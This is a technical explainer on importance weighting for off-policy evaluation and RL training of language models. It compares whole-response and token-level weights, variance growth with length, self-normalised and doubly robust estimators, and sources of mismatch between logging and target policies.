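# Token-level and whole-response importance weighting for language model policies

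## Background: one generated response described two ways

Importance weighting estimates properties of one probability distribution using samples from another. It weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. Language model researchers need this method when the model that generated a set of responses differs from the model they want to evaluate or train. Because a response is a sequence of tokens, they can weight the whole response or each token separately, and the two approaches can give different results.

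Chat logs are the clearest example. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one from the Meta AI chatbot, where users could long-press a response to give it a "Love Reaction". Each record holds up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 or 0 for whether the user gave the reaction. Suppose the developer changes the chatbot and wants to estimate, before releasing it, how often its responses would get a Love Reaction, or wants to train the changed model on the old records. The log only has ratings for the old model's responses. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) describes the same gap in a related problem, where a system chooses which prompt to give a language model and the log has no rewards for the sentences that other prompts would have produced.

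A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A rule of this sort for choosing actions is a *policy*. Throughout, $\mu$ is the logging policy, the model that wrote the responses in the data, and $\pi$ is the target policy, the model whose average reward the developer wants to estimate or improve. The probability that $\pi$ writes a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of its token probabilities:

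$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The user's rating $R(x,y)$ is an *outcome reward*, a single score for the finished response with nothing for the tokens along the way. What the developer is after is an expectation, the long-run average of that reward over prompts from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and over $\pi$'s own responses to them:

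$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\,[R(x,y)].$$

An estimate of $J(\pi)$ from a finite log can be inaccurate because of bias or variance. *Bias* is the difference between the estimate's average over many repetitions of the logging and the true value. *Variance* measures how widely the estimate scatters from one repetition to the next. Most disputes about weighting are about how much bias to accept in exchange for less variance.

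### One action or many

The simpler description treats the whole response as one action, which makes the problem a *contextual bandit*. *RL on Language under Single-step Settings* defines this as a problem in which a context arrives from a fixed distribution, the agent picks one action and collects a reward, and the round ends. Here the context is the prompt, which comes from the dataset regardless of what the model wrote before. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that this is the natural description for training on human preferences, because only full responses receive a true reward.

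The other description treats every token as an action. It is a *Markov decision process*, a process in which each action changes the state from which the next action starts. *From r to Q* (2024) sets it out formally for language models, and Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, add the outcome reward:

- The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, $(x,y_{<t})$.
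- The action $a_t$ is the next token, $y_t$.
- The transition appends the token to the text, with no randomness of its own.
- The reward is 0 at every step until the model produces its end-of-response token, and then it is $R(x,y)$.

The rewards along any path add up to $R(x,y)$, so the average total reward is again $J(\pi)$ and the two descriptions have the same objective. The token description also lets us evaluate unfinished responses. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected reward if $\pi$ continues from the text $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the next token is $a$ and $\pi$ continues from there. The *advantage*, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, is how much better this token is than $\pi$'s average choice at that point. All three quantities depend on which policy finishes the response, and the mix of unfinished texts depends on which policy generates them. The rating of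 a finished response and the supply of prompts do not depend on the policy.

Both descriptions simplify real systems a little. Many training set-ups apply a small penalty at each token for drifting from a reference model, so the intermediate rewards are not quite zero. When a model calls a tool, reads the result and continues writing, part of the next state comes from outside the model, and its earlier output affects its later input. *RL on Language under Single-step Settings* therefore reserves the bandit description for single-turn tasks such as answering one maths question.

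A toy example, reused in later sections, makes the difference easy to check by hand. Every response has two tokens, each "a" or "b". At each position, regardless of the previous token, the logging policy $\mu$ generates "a" with probability 0.5, and the target policy $\pi$ generates it with probability 0.8. The reward is 1 for "aa" and 0 otherwise, so the true average rewards are $0.5^2=0.25$ for $\mu$ and $0.8^2=0.64$ for $\pi$.

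Described as a bandit, the toy case has four actions and no further structure. In the token description, a first "a" raises the value under $\mu$ from 0.25 to 0.5, so its advantage is 0.25. Under $\pi$, the same token raises the value from 0.64 to 0.8, so its advantage is only 0.16.

### Reweighting the logged responses

To estimate $\pi$'s average reward from $\mu$'s responses, write the average for one prompt as a sum over all possible responses, then multiply and divide each term by $\mu(y\mid x)$:

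$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)R(x,y)=\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,R(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[w(y)\,R(x,y)].$$

This is the importance-sampling identity. The fraction $w(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ is the *whole-response weight*. Because both probabilities are products over tokens, so is the weight:

$$w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

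Each $\rho_t$ is a *token ratio*. In the toy case the token ratio is $0.8/0.5=1.6$ for "a" and $0.2/0.5=0.4$ for "b".

| Response | Probability under μ | Probability under π | Token ratios | Whole-response weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.6, 1.6 | 2.56 | 1 |
| ab | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.6, 0.4 | 0.64 | 0 |
| ba | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.4, 1.6 | 0.64 | 0 |
| bb | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |

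Only "aa" has a nonzero reward, so the weighted average reward under $\mu$ is $0.25\times2.56\times1=0.64$, which equals the expected reward under $\pi$. The weights average to 1 under $\mu$, as they must.

The identity requires that $\mu(y\mid x)>0$ whenever $\pi(y\mid x)>0$. *Lecture 20*, a set of McGill University slides on off-policy learning, gives this condition its textbook name, the assumption of coverage. If $\mu$ always began with "b", the log would never contain "aa", and every weighted average would be 0, while the true value is 0.64. Deployed chatbots can break the condition unintentionally through top-p sampling, a common setting that discards the least likely tokens before drawing. The probability of those tokens under $\mu$ is then zero, while $\pi$ may still use them.

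As Han and Hu explain, a single pass of $\pi$ over an existing response yields all its token probabilities, which is usually much faster than generating text. The software that generates the response has to record the probabilities under $\mu$ as it does so, because a log with only the text and the rating lacks the denominator of $w$. Since $w$ is a product, its variance also tends to grow quickly with the length of the response.

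### On fresh samples the choice makes no difference

Training needs a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the average reward rises. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Applying this to the sum over responses gives the REINFORCE gradient for one prompt:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

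The left-hand form treats the response as one action. The right-hand form treats each token as an action and multiplies its term by the reward still to come, which is $R(x,y)$ at every position when there is a single undiscounted reward at the end. The two are equal because the logarithm of a product is a sum. *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* states the consequence that, when every response is a fresh sample from $\pi$, no importance weights appear and the split into one action or many does not matter.

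Subtracting a *baseline* $b$ from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero under $\pi$, and any $b$ that does not depend on the response drops out. A good baseline, such as the average reward of other responses to the same prompt, lowers the variance of the gradient. In the token description, the baseline can differ at every position without changing the average gradient, and subtracting $V^\pi(s_t)$ from the reward gives an estimate of the advantage.

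In a similar comparison, Ahmadian and colleagues trained one set of models with a learned baseline at each position and another with a single moving average of past rewards. GPT-4 then judged the outputs against reference answers. On a summarisation dataset, the win rates were 70.4% with the per-position baseline and 70.7% with the single one. On a dialogue dataset, they were 36.4% and 37.9% for a Pythia model and 52.3% and 55.3% for a Llama model. The first two pairs are near ties, as the equality predicts. The wider Llama gap is still consistent with the equality, which covers only the average gradient, and a learned baseline can be poor. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that modelling unfinished responses is unnecessary, but they trained on nearly fresh samples, so the result is only weak evidence about old data.

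The equality fails when the data come from $\mu$, and the toy case shows by how much. If $\pi$ gives "a" probability $p$ at both positions, then $J=p^2$, and its true slope at $p=0.8$ is $2p=1.6$. Each "a" contributes $1/p=1.25$ to the gradient of the log-probability, so "aa" contributes 2.5.

- Fresh samples from $\pi$ give $0.64\times2.5=1.6$.
- Samples from $\mu$ with the whole-response weight give $0.25\times2.56\times2.5=1.6$.
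- Samples from $\mu$ with each token's own ratio give $0.25\times1.6\times2.5=1.0$.

The last figure is the exact slope of a different quantity, the *surrogate objective*. If $\mu$ and $\pi$ were the same, every ratio would be 1 and all the figures would agree.

### Why the logging and target policies differ

With old chat logs, the token ratios can be far from 1 because the developer has retrained the model or changed how it runs since users gave their ratings.

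In training, the usual reason is *policy staleness*, meaning that updates have changed the model since it wrote the responses. Generating text is slow, so a trainer typically samples a large batch and takes several steps on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice, and the data comes from the current policy only on the first step. Asynchronous systems also let some machines keep generating with older parameters while others train. Lambert attributes their appeal to reasoning models, whose answers can run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens. Without asynchronous generation, most of the hardware can sit idle while the longest answer finishes. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that in such systems several successive versions of the model can write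 parts of the same response.

*Engine mismatch* arises even without a parameter update. Most training systems generate text with one program, an inference engine such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. These programs use different low-level routines and sometimes different numerical precision, so identical parameters yield slightly different token probabilities. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, so a small numerical difference can switch a token to another sub-network. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) therefore treats the two programs as two policies even when they share every parameter, and notes that the inference engine's version is the one developers deploy.

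Both sources can be present at once, and Zheng and colleagues separate them by inserting the training program's probability at the old parameters:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{engine mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{policy staleness}}.$$

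Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the two factors during training. They found that the engine factor stayed roughly constant, while the staleness factor grew because the trainer's own updates produce it and each badly corrected update feeds into the next. They also measured the effect of ignoring the difference. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, started at 8.2% accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and reached 46.5% after 40 steps of training on fresh samples. With an inference engine running at reduced 8-bit precision and no correction, it reached 26.4%. When all the responses came from the initial parameters, it fell to 0.2%. These were short runs on a small model with 64 test problems, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the gap between the two sources is very large.

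Some mismatches come from record-keeping errors, which neither kind of weight corrects. Li and colleagues list several that affect chat logs. If the log stores only text, tokenizing it again may produce different tokens from those sampled from $\mu$, so the log should keep the original token identifiers. The recorded probabilities should come from the distribution each token was sampled from, after any top-p cut. If someone filters responses by rating before saving them, the log is no longer a sample from $\mu$, and the identity above does not apply.

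## Estimating a new model's average reward from logged responses

A developer who only wants to know how the changed chatbot would score can use the importance-sampling identity directly. With $n$ records, where response $i$ has the whole-response weight $w_i$ and the rating $R_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iR_i.$$

The importance-weighted estimate has a long-run average of $J(\pi)$, as long as the logging model $\mu$ can produce every response that the new model $\pi$ can. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) adds a condition that is easy to break: $\pi$ must not depend on the records used to evaluate it. If the developer trains on the whole log and then evaluates on it, the estimate is no longer unbiased, so the developer must keep part of the log out of training.

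The plain estimate has an odd defect. If every user gave a rating of 1, any model's average would be 1, yet $\hat J_{\text{IS}}$ would equal the average of the weights, which only approaches 1 as the log grows. *Self-normalised* importance sampling, or weighted importance sampling in the older literature, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat J_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iR_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i}.$$

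This is a weighted average, so it lies between the lowest and highest ratings. Its bias shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Its variance in a large log is about $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2(R-J)^2]/n$, where $J$ is the true average.

In the two-token example, where the true average reward is 0.64, the self-normalised estimate has a variance of $0.30/n$, compared with $1.23/n$ for the plain estimate. With 100 responses, their standard errors are about 0.055 and 0.11. The self-normalised estimate also has a bias of about −0.005, which is worth accepting to halve the standard error.

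Both formulas use a single weight per response. Treating each token as a separate action suggests estimators that use fewer probability ratios, and these work well in many sequential problems. But when the only reward is an outcome reward, given for the complete response, they still need the ratio for every token.

### Rewards that arrive before the end

Suppose for a moment that a reward $r_t$ can follow any token, and write $w_{1:t}=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\rho_i$ for the prefix weight. Precup, Sutton and Singh introduced *per-decision importance sampling* in 2000. It weights each reward only by the ratios up to that moment. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, write it, without discounting, as

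$$\hat J_{\text{PD}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_{1:t}\,r_t$$

for one response, to be averaged over the log. The idea is that a reward cannot depend on tokens that come after it. Whatever the text so far, the next token ratio averages to 1 under $\mu$:

$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=1.$$

The product of all the ratios after position $t$ therefore also averages to 1, and leaving it out of the weight on $r_t$ does not change the mean.

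Now let the reward be an outcome reward, so that $r_1=\dots=r_{T-1}=0$ and $r_T=R$. All terms but one vanish:

$$\hat J_{\text{PD}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}w_{1:t}\cdot 0+w_{1:T}\,R=w\,R.$$

The two estimators give the same number on every response because no token comes after the reward. The self-normalised versions are also equal if the developer pads shorter responses with ratios of 1 to a common length.

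Per-decision weights matter only when some of the reward comes before the end of the response. One example is a penalty at each token for drifting from a reference model, usually a *KL penalty*. The penalty at position 5 needs only five ratios, even if the response has 500 tokens. But this penalty does not require a human rating, so if the developer can run $\pi$, they can measure it on fresh samples without weights.

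A better case is a conversation in which the user rates every turn. The weight on the rating of turn 3 then includes only the ratios for the model's tokens in turns 1 to 3. The user's words add no ratios, since a user who reads the same text replies the same way whichever model wrote it.

### Weighting by how often each state occurs

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid the product of action ratios. They weight each reward by the ratio of how often $\pi$ and $\mu$ visit the state, times the ratio of their probabilities for the action taken there. Their motivating example is a ring of states where each action moves one step clockwise or counterclockwise. The logging policy steps clockwise with some fixed probability, and the target policy steps counterclockwise with that same probability. The variance of the product of action ratios grows exponentially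 with the length of the walk. But by symmetry, both policies visit every state equally often, so the state ratio is always 1 and each reward's weight is just the ratio for one action.

This works because many different walks end at the same place. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill state the general relation as a lemma. If $d_t^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, then

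$$\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d_t^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)}=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w_{1:t}\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

The state ratio is the prefix weight averaged over all the histories that lead to a given state and action. Averaging removes variance when there are many histories.

For a language model, exactly one history leads to each state, because the state is the prompt plus all the text so far. There is therefore nothing to average over. The probability of reaching position $t$ with a given text is the probability of the prompt times the product of the token probabilities. When we divide this probability under the new model by the same probability under the logging model, the prompt's probability cancels and leaves $w_{1:t}$. At the last token, where the rating arrives, $w_{1:t}$ equals the whole-response weight $w$.

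If a rating depended only on some feature $f(y)$, such as the final answer to a maths question, the developer could average the weights over responses that share that feature. This replaces $w$ with $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\mid f(y)]$, the ratio of the probabilities that $\pi$ and $\mu$ produce that answer. By the law of total variance, the estimate's variance would be no larger than before. However, human ratings of chat depend on much more than a final answer, and ignoring a feature that users care about biases the estimate.

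Even when rewards do arrive early, neither method is guaranteed to help. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill constructed three small problems with two steps, two actions, deterministic transitions and a logging policy that picks each action half the time. They worked out the exact variance of each estimator:

| Example | Product of all ratios | Per-decision weights | State ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.12 | 0.2448 | 0.20 |
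| 1b | 0.5424 | 0.4528 | 0.52 |
| 1c | 0.2304 | 0.2688 | 0.32 |

In example 1a, per-decision weighting doubles the variance compared with weighting by the full product. The first step always pays 1. The second step pays 1 for action 2 and nothing for action 1. The target policy picks action 1 with probability 0.6 at both steps, and the importance ratios are 1.2 for action 1 and 0.8 for action 2. The path with action 1 and then action 2 has a total reward of 2, which the full product turns into $1.2\times0.8\times2=1.92$, while per-decision weighting gives $1.2+0.96=2.16$. For action 2 followed by action 1, the full product gives 0.96 and per-decision weighting gives 0.80. In this example, the later ratio happens to pull extreme totals back towards the mean of 1.4, and per-decision weighting removes that ratio from the first reward.

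A shorter product of ratios reduces the variance of each weighted reward, but the variance of their sum also depends on the covariances between them, which can increase. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that per-decision weighting cannot increase the variance if weights and weighted rewards are positively correlated, which they expect when the target policy is close to the best one. A single response with an outcome reward has only one term, so there are no covariances between terms.

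### How the variance grows with length

The whole product is therefore unavoidable for an unbiased weight on a rated response, and its variance is easy to derive. At one position, define the chi-squared divergence between the two models' next-token distributions as

$$\chi^2=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a\mid s)-\mu(a\mid s))^2}{\mu(a\mid s)}.$$

Multiplying out the square gives $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho_t^2]=1+\chi^2$. If the token ratios are independent across positions, the average of the squared product is the product of the averages. Since $w$ averages to 1, its variance is its mean square minus 1. With the same $\chi^2$ at every position,

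$$\operatorname{Var}_\mu(w)=(1+\chi^2)^T-1.$$

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves the version in which $\chi^2$ differs from position to position and the power becomes a product. The power formula doesn't require independence, which is a strong assumption for text. It holds exactly if $\chi^2$ has the same value after every possible prefix, and if $\chi^2$ is at least $\delta$ after every prefix, $(1+\delta)^T-1$ is a lower bound.

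In the two-token example, $\chi^2=0.36$ and the variance of the weight is $1.36^2-1=0.85$. A much smaller difference between the models is more realistic. For example, $\chi^2=0.01$ when the odds of a two-way choice shift from 50:50 to 55:45.

| Tokens in the response | 1 + variance of the weight, at χ² = 0.01 | Effective sample size, as a share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 91% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 37% |
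| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 0.005% |

The last column translates the variance into lost data. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{1+\operatorname{Var}_\mu(w)}.$$

If all the weights are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}=n$. If one weight is far larger than the rest, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to 1. In the two-token example, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 54 for 100 responses. Because $n_{\text{eff}}$ doesn't depend on the ratings, it is only a rough guide to the precision of a particular estimate. It can also be too high, because the largest possible weights belong to responses that $\mu$ rarely generates, and a short log may contain none of them.

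To illustrate the 1,000-token row, suppose each token is a two-way choice and $\pi$ raises the probability of one option from 50% under $\mu$ to 55%. A typical logged response has 500 tokens of each kind, so its weight is $1.1^{500}\times0.9^{500}\approx0.007$. The weights still average to 1 in the long run, so a few must be very large. More than half of the total weight belongs to responses with 550 or more of the favoured token, which make up fewer than one in a thousand responses sampled from $\mu$. A modest log will probably miss most of that weight, making the plain estimate far too low.

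Real responses are less uniform than this. At most positions in a fluent sentence, the next token is nearly certain under both models and $\chi^2$ is close to zero. At a few positions, several tokens are plausible and $\chi^2$ can be larger. When the individual values are small, the logarithm of $1+\operatorname{Var}_\mu(w)$ is roughly their sum. A long response from two nearly identical models can therefore be safer to reweight than a short one from two very different models.

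Could some dependence between tokens rescue the estimate? Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, give an upper bound that grows exponentially with length, which by itself leaves room for better behaviour. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove an exponential lower bound, but for processes that keep returning to the same regions of their state space. Text that only ever gets longer never returns to a state, so their theorem does not carry over directly. A short argument covers language models. The mean square of $w$ under $\mu$ equals the mean of $w$ under $\pi$, and the mean of an exponential is at least the exponential of the mean, so

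$$1+\operatorname{Var}_\mu(w)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]\;\ge\;\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log w]\big)=\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses, which equals the sum of the average per-token divergences under $\pi$. If the per-token average stays above some fixed positive value, the variance grows at least exponentially with length, even without independence.

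The quantity of interest is $wR$ rather than $w$, and the reward can make matters better or worse. For ratings of 0 or 1,

$$\operatorname{Var}_\mu(wR)=J(\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[w\mid R=1]-J(\pi)^2,$$

so what counts is how large the weights are on the responses that users liked. If training has made $\pi$ more likely to write exactly those responses, their weights are the large ones, as with "aa" in the example.

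### Why self-normalising does not remove the problem

Dividing by the sum of the weights worked well with two tokens, but it fails on a simple problem from *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017), which translates directly to tokens. Every response has $H$ tokens, each "a" or "b", and earns a reward of 1 if all of them are "a" and 0 otherwise. The logging policy picks each token with probability one half. The target policy always writes "a", so its true average reward is 1.

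One response in $2^H$ is all "a" and has weight $2^H$, while all the others have weight 0. The plain estimate is unbiased, with variance $(2^H-1)/n$. Guo and colleagues remark that per-decision and ordinary weighting are equivalent here because the reward comes only at the end.

The self-normalised estimate is no better. It is exactly 1 if the log contains at least one all-"a" response. Otherwise every weight is zero and the fraction is undefined. Guo and colleagues set it to 0 in that case, which is its limit as $\pi$'s probability of writing "a" approaches 1. The estimate looks stable because its variance never exceeds 1/4, but its bias has size $(1-2^{-H})^n$. For 20 tokens, reducing the bias to 1/2 takes about 727,000 responses.

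The same thing happens less visibly in ordinary logs. When one weight is much larger than the rest, the self-normalised estimate is close to the rating of that one response. Because the estimate stays between 0 and 1, the problem is harder to notice than when a plain estimate gives 3 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Liu, Tang and colleagues likewise conclude that self-normalised estimators often have lower variance but that their exponential dependence on length is unavoidable in general.

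### Leaving some of the ratios out

If the full product is too noisy, a developer can use less of it and accept some bias. Guo and colleagues give an exact expression for the cost. Split the product into two parts, $w=W_1W_2$, where $W_1$ averages to 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[W_1W_2R]=\mathbb{E}_\mu[W_2R]+\operatorname{Cov}_\mu(W_1,\,W_2R).$$

Dropping $W_1$ changes the average by exactly the covariance between $W_1$ and the rest of the weighted reward. If the early ratios are uncorrelated with the rest of the weighted reward, the developer can drop them without changing the average.

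The two-token example has three natural ways to use less than the full product. One keeps only the ratio of the final token. Another ignores the ratios altogether. The third is less obvious. Writing each ratio as $1+(\rho_t-1)$ and multiplying out the product gives

$$w=1+\sum_t(\rho_t-1)+\sum_{s<t}(\rho_s-1)(\rho_t-1)+\dots,$$

and the *first-order weight* stops after the first sum. It matters because the usual token-level training methods are closely related to it. Its variance is only the sum of the per-token $\chi^2$ values, so at 1,000 tokens and $\chi^2=0.01$ it is 10 instead of about 21,000. It can even be negative, as for "bb", whose first-order weight is $1-0.6-0.6=-0.2$.

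| Weight on the reward | Value for "aa" | Mean (true value 0.64) | Variance per response | Typical error with 10 responses | Typical error with 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response weight | 2.56 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| First-order weight | 2.20 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Final-token ratio alone | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| No weight | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

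The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance of the average. The first-order weight omits the term $0.6\times0.6=0.36$ on "aa", which makes up a quarter of the responses, so the bias is 0.09. The final-token ratio omits the covariance in the formula of Guo and colleagues, which is $0.64-0.40=0.24$. With no weight, the estimate is the old model's average.

With 10 responses, both shortcuts have a slightly smaller typical error than the exact weight. From 40 responses on, the exact weight is the best of the four. More data doesn't remove the bias of the other three, because averaging reduces only the variance. For long responses, the variance of the exact weight can be so large that no realistic log has enough responses to make it the best choice. Capping the largest weights, covered in its own section below, also accepts some bias to reduce variance.

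Guo and colleagues turned their formula into an algorithm, *Incremental Importance Sampling*. For each reward, it keeps only the $k$ most recent ratios, choosing the value of $k$ that minimizes the estimated sum of squared covariance and variance. On a test problem of fifty nearly independent episodes in a row, it had about a tenth of the mean squared error of the other estimators. That problem suits the method unusually well, because decisions in one episode hardly affect rewards in the next. In a single response, the opening sentences may decide the rating, in which case the most recent ratios are not the ones that matter most.

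Bossens and Thomas instead use the state to decide which ratios to drop, removing the ratio wherever the available actions all lead to nearly the same expected reward. In text, that might be a choice between "but" and "however". Their variance bound is then exponential only in the number of ratios that remain. Unimportant positions are harder to find in a chat log than in their small problems. The same states recur in those problems, so one can tell from the data which actions matter, but a long prefix occurs about once in a chat log. The developer would need a model that predicts ratings from unfinished text, and such a model has a better use than choosing which ratios to drop.

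### Adding a value model

With a model that predicts ratings, a developer could sample new responses from $\pi$ and average their predicted ratings, without importance weights. The variance would be low, but Jiang and Li warn that the bias of such estimates is generally hard to quantify from data. Their *doubly robust* estimator starts from the predictions and corrects them with importance weights. This estimator is the only substantial addition that the token-level description makes to evaluation.

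Let $\hat Q(s_t,a)$ be the model's prediction of the final rating if the next token is $a$ and $\pi$ writes the rest. Let $\hat V(s_t)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_t)\hat Q(s_t,a)$ be its average over $\pi$'s next token. With an outcome reward, set $G_{T+1}=R$ and work backwards through the response:

$$G_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big[G_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,y_t)\big],\qquad t=T,\,T-1,\dots,1.$$

The estimate is the average of $G_1$ over the log. If the model predicts 0 everywhere, $G_1=wR$, the same as without the model. For any other predictions, $\rho_t\hat Q(s_t,y_t)$ averages to $\hat V(s_t)$ under $\mu$, so the added terms cancel on average and the estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor. The only condition is that the model must be fitted on different records from those in the average. Jiang and Li split the data, fit the model on one part and average over the other, then swap the parts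 so that every record contributes to the average.

A value model fit to a log tends to predict the reward a text would get if $\mu$ finished it, because $\mu$ wrote the logged responses. In the two-token example, such a model predicts 0.5 after a first "a", 0 after a first "b", and the correct rating for each finished response. Then $\hat V$ is 0.4 at the start and 0.8 after "a". Every response that begins with "a" gets $G_1=0.4+1.6\times(0.8-0.5)=0.88$, and every response that begins with "b" gets 0.40. The average is 0.64, the correct value, because the ratios correct for predictions made for the wrong policy. The variance is 0.058 instead of 1.23.

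Jiang and Li give the variance as a recursion. Applied to one prompt and an outcome reward, it unrolls to

$$\operatorname{Var}(G_1)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[w_{1:t-1}^2\operatorname{Var}\big(\rho_t\Delta_t\mid s_t\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^2\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x,y)\big],$$

where $\Delta_t=\hat Q(s_t,y_t)-Q^\pi(s_t,y_t)$ is the model's error at position $t$. The squared prefix weight multiplies each error, so mistakes late in a long response are the expensive ones. In the example, the model errs only at the first token, where no ratio has yet accumulated. Suppose instead that it predicted 0.5 for the finished response "aa", whose rating is 1, and passed this mistake back to the earlier positions. The variance would then be 0.31, a quarter of the original.

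There is a practical obstacle. $\hat V(s_t)$ is a sum over the whole vocabulary, while the value networks in most training systems output a single number per position. If the developer uses that number both as $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ and as $\hat Q(s_t,y_t)$, the intermediate terms cancel and what remains is

$$\hat V(x)+w\,\big[R-\hat R(x,y)\big],$$

with $\hat R(x,y)$ the predicted rating of the finished response. This is the doubly robust estimator for a bandit, with the response as one action. It is unbiased only if $\hat V(x)$ is truly the average of $\hat R$ over $\pi$'s responses, which a separate output of a network will not guarantee. Sampling fresh responses from $\pi$ and averaging their predicted ratings solves this, and it requires only a reward model. The token-level recursion does better than this simpler version only where its predictions for unfinished text are more accurate than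 the averages that its final predictions imply.

Neither version escapes the last term of the variance, in which the full squared weight multiplies the randomness of the rating itself. Jiang and Li prove that this is no accident of their estimator. They consider processes whose state is the full history and whose reward comes only at the end, which describes a language model with an outcome reward. If the evaluator assumes nothing about how rewards depend on the history, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below a certain bound. Appending a token involves no chance, so for a language model their bound reduces to two terms:

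$$\operatorname{Var}_x\big(V^\pi(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^2\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x,y)\big].$$

A program that checks maths answers always gives the same response the same rating, so the second term is zero and an accurate value model can in principle remove nearly all of the extra variance. Users' ratings of the same response can vary. If every response had a 10% chance of a Love Reaction, the variance of each rating would be 0.09, and with 1,000 tokens at $\chi^2=0.01$ the second term would be about 1,900 per response. In that case, an evaluator willing to assume that every response had the same reaction rate could average the logged ratings and get a very accurate estimate. Getting past the bound on long responses requires an assumption about which responses earn similar ratings, and the estimate is only as good as that assumption.

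Jiang and Li's experiments show the gain from doubly robust estimation when a decent value model is available. On Mountain Car, a standard control problem with 100 steps and three actions, they used 5,000 logged trajectories and four target policies at different distances from the logging policy. With a suitable split of the data, the doubly robust estimate had a smaller error for all four policies than per-decision weighting, with or without self-normalisation, even though the weighting methods used all the data. On a sailing problem, self-normalised weights matched the doubly robust estimate for two of the four policies. Both problems have only a few state variables, so their rewards are far easier to predict than a person's opinion of a chatbot's answer.

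### Evaluations of language models on logged feedback

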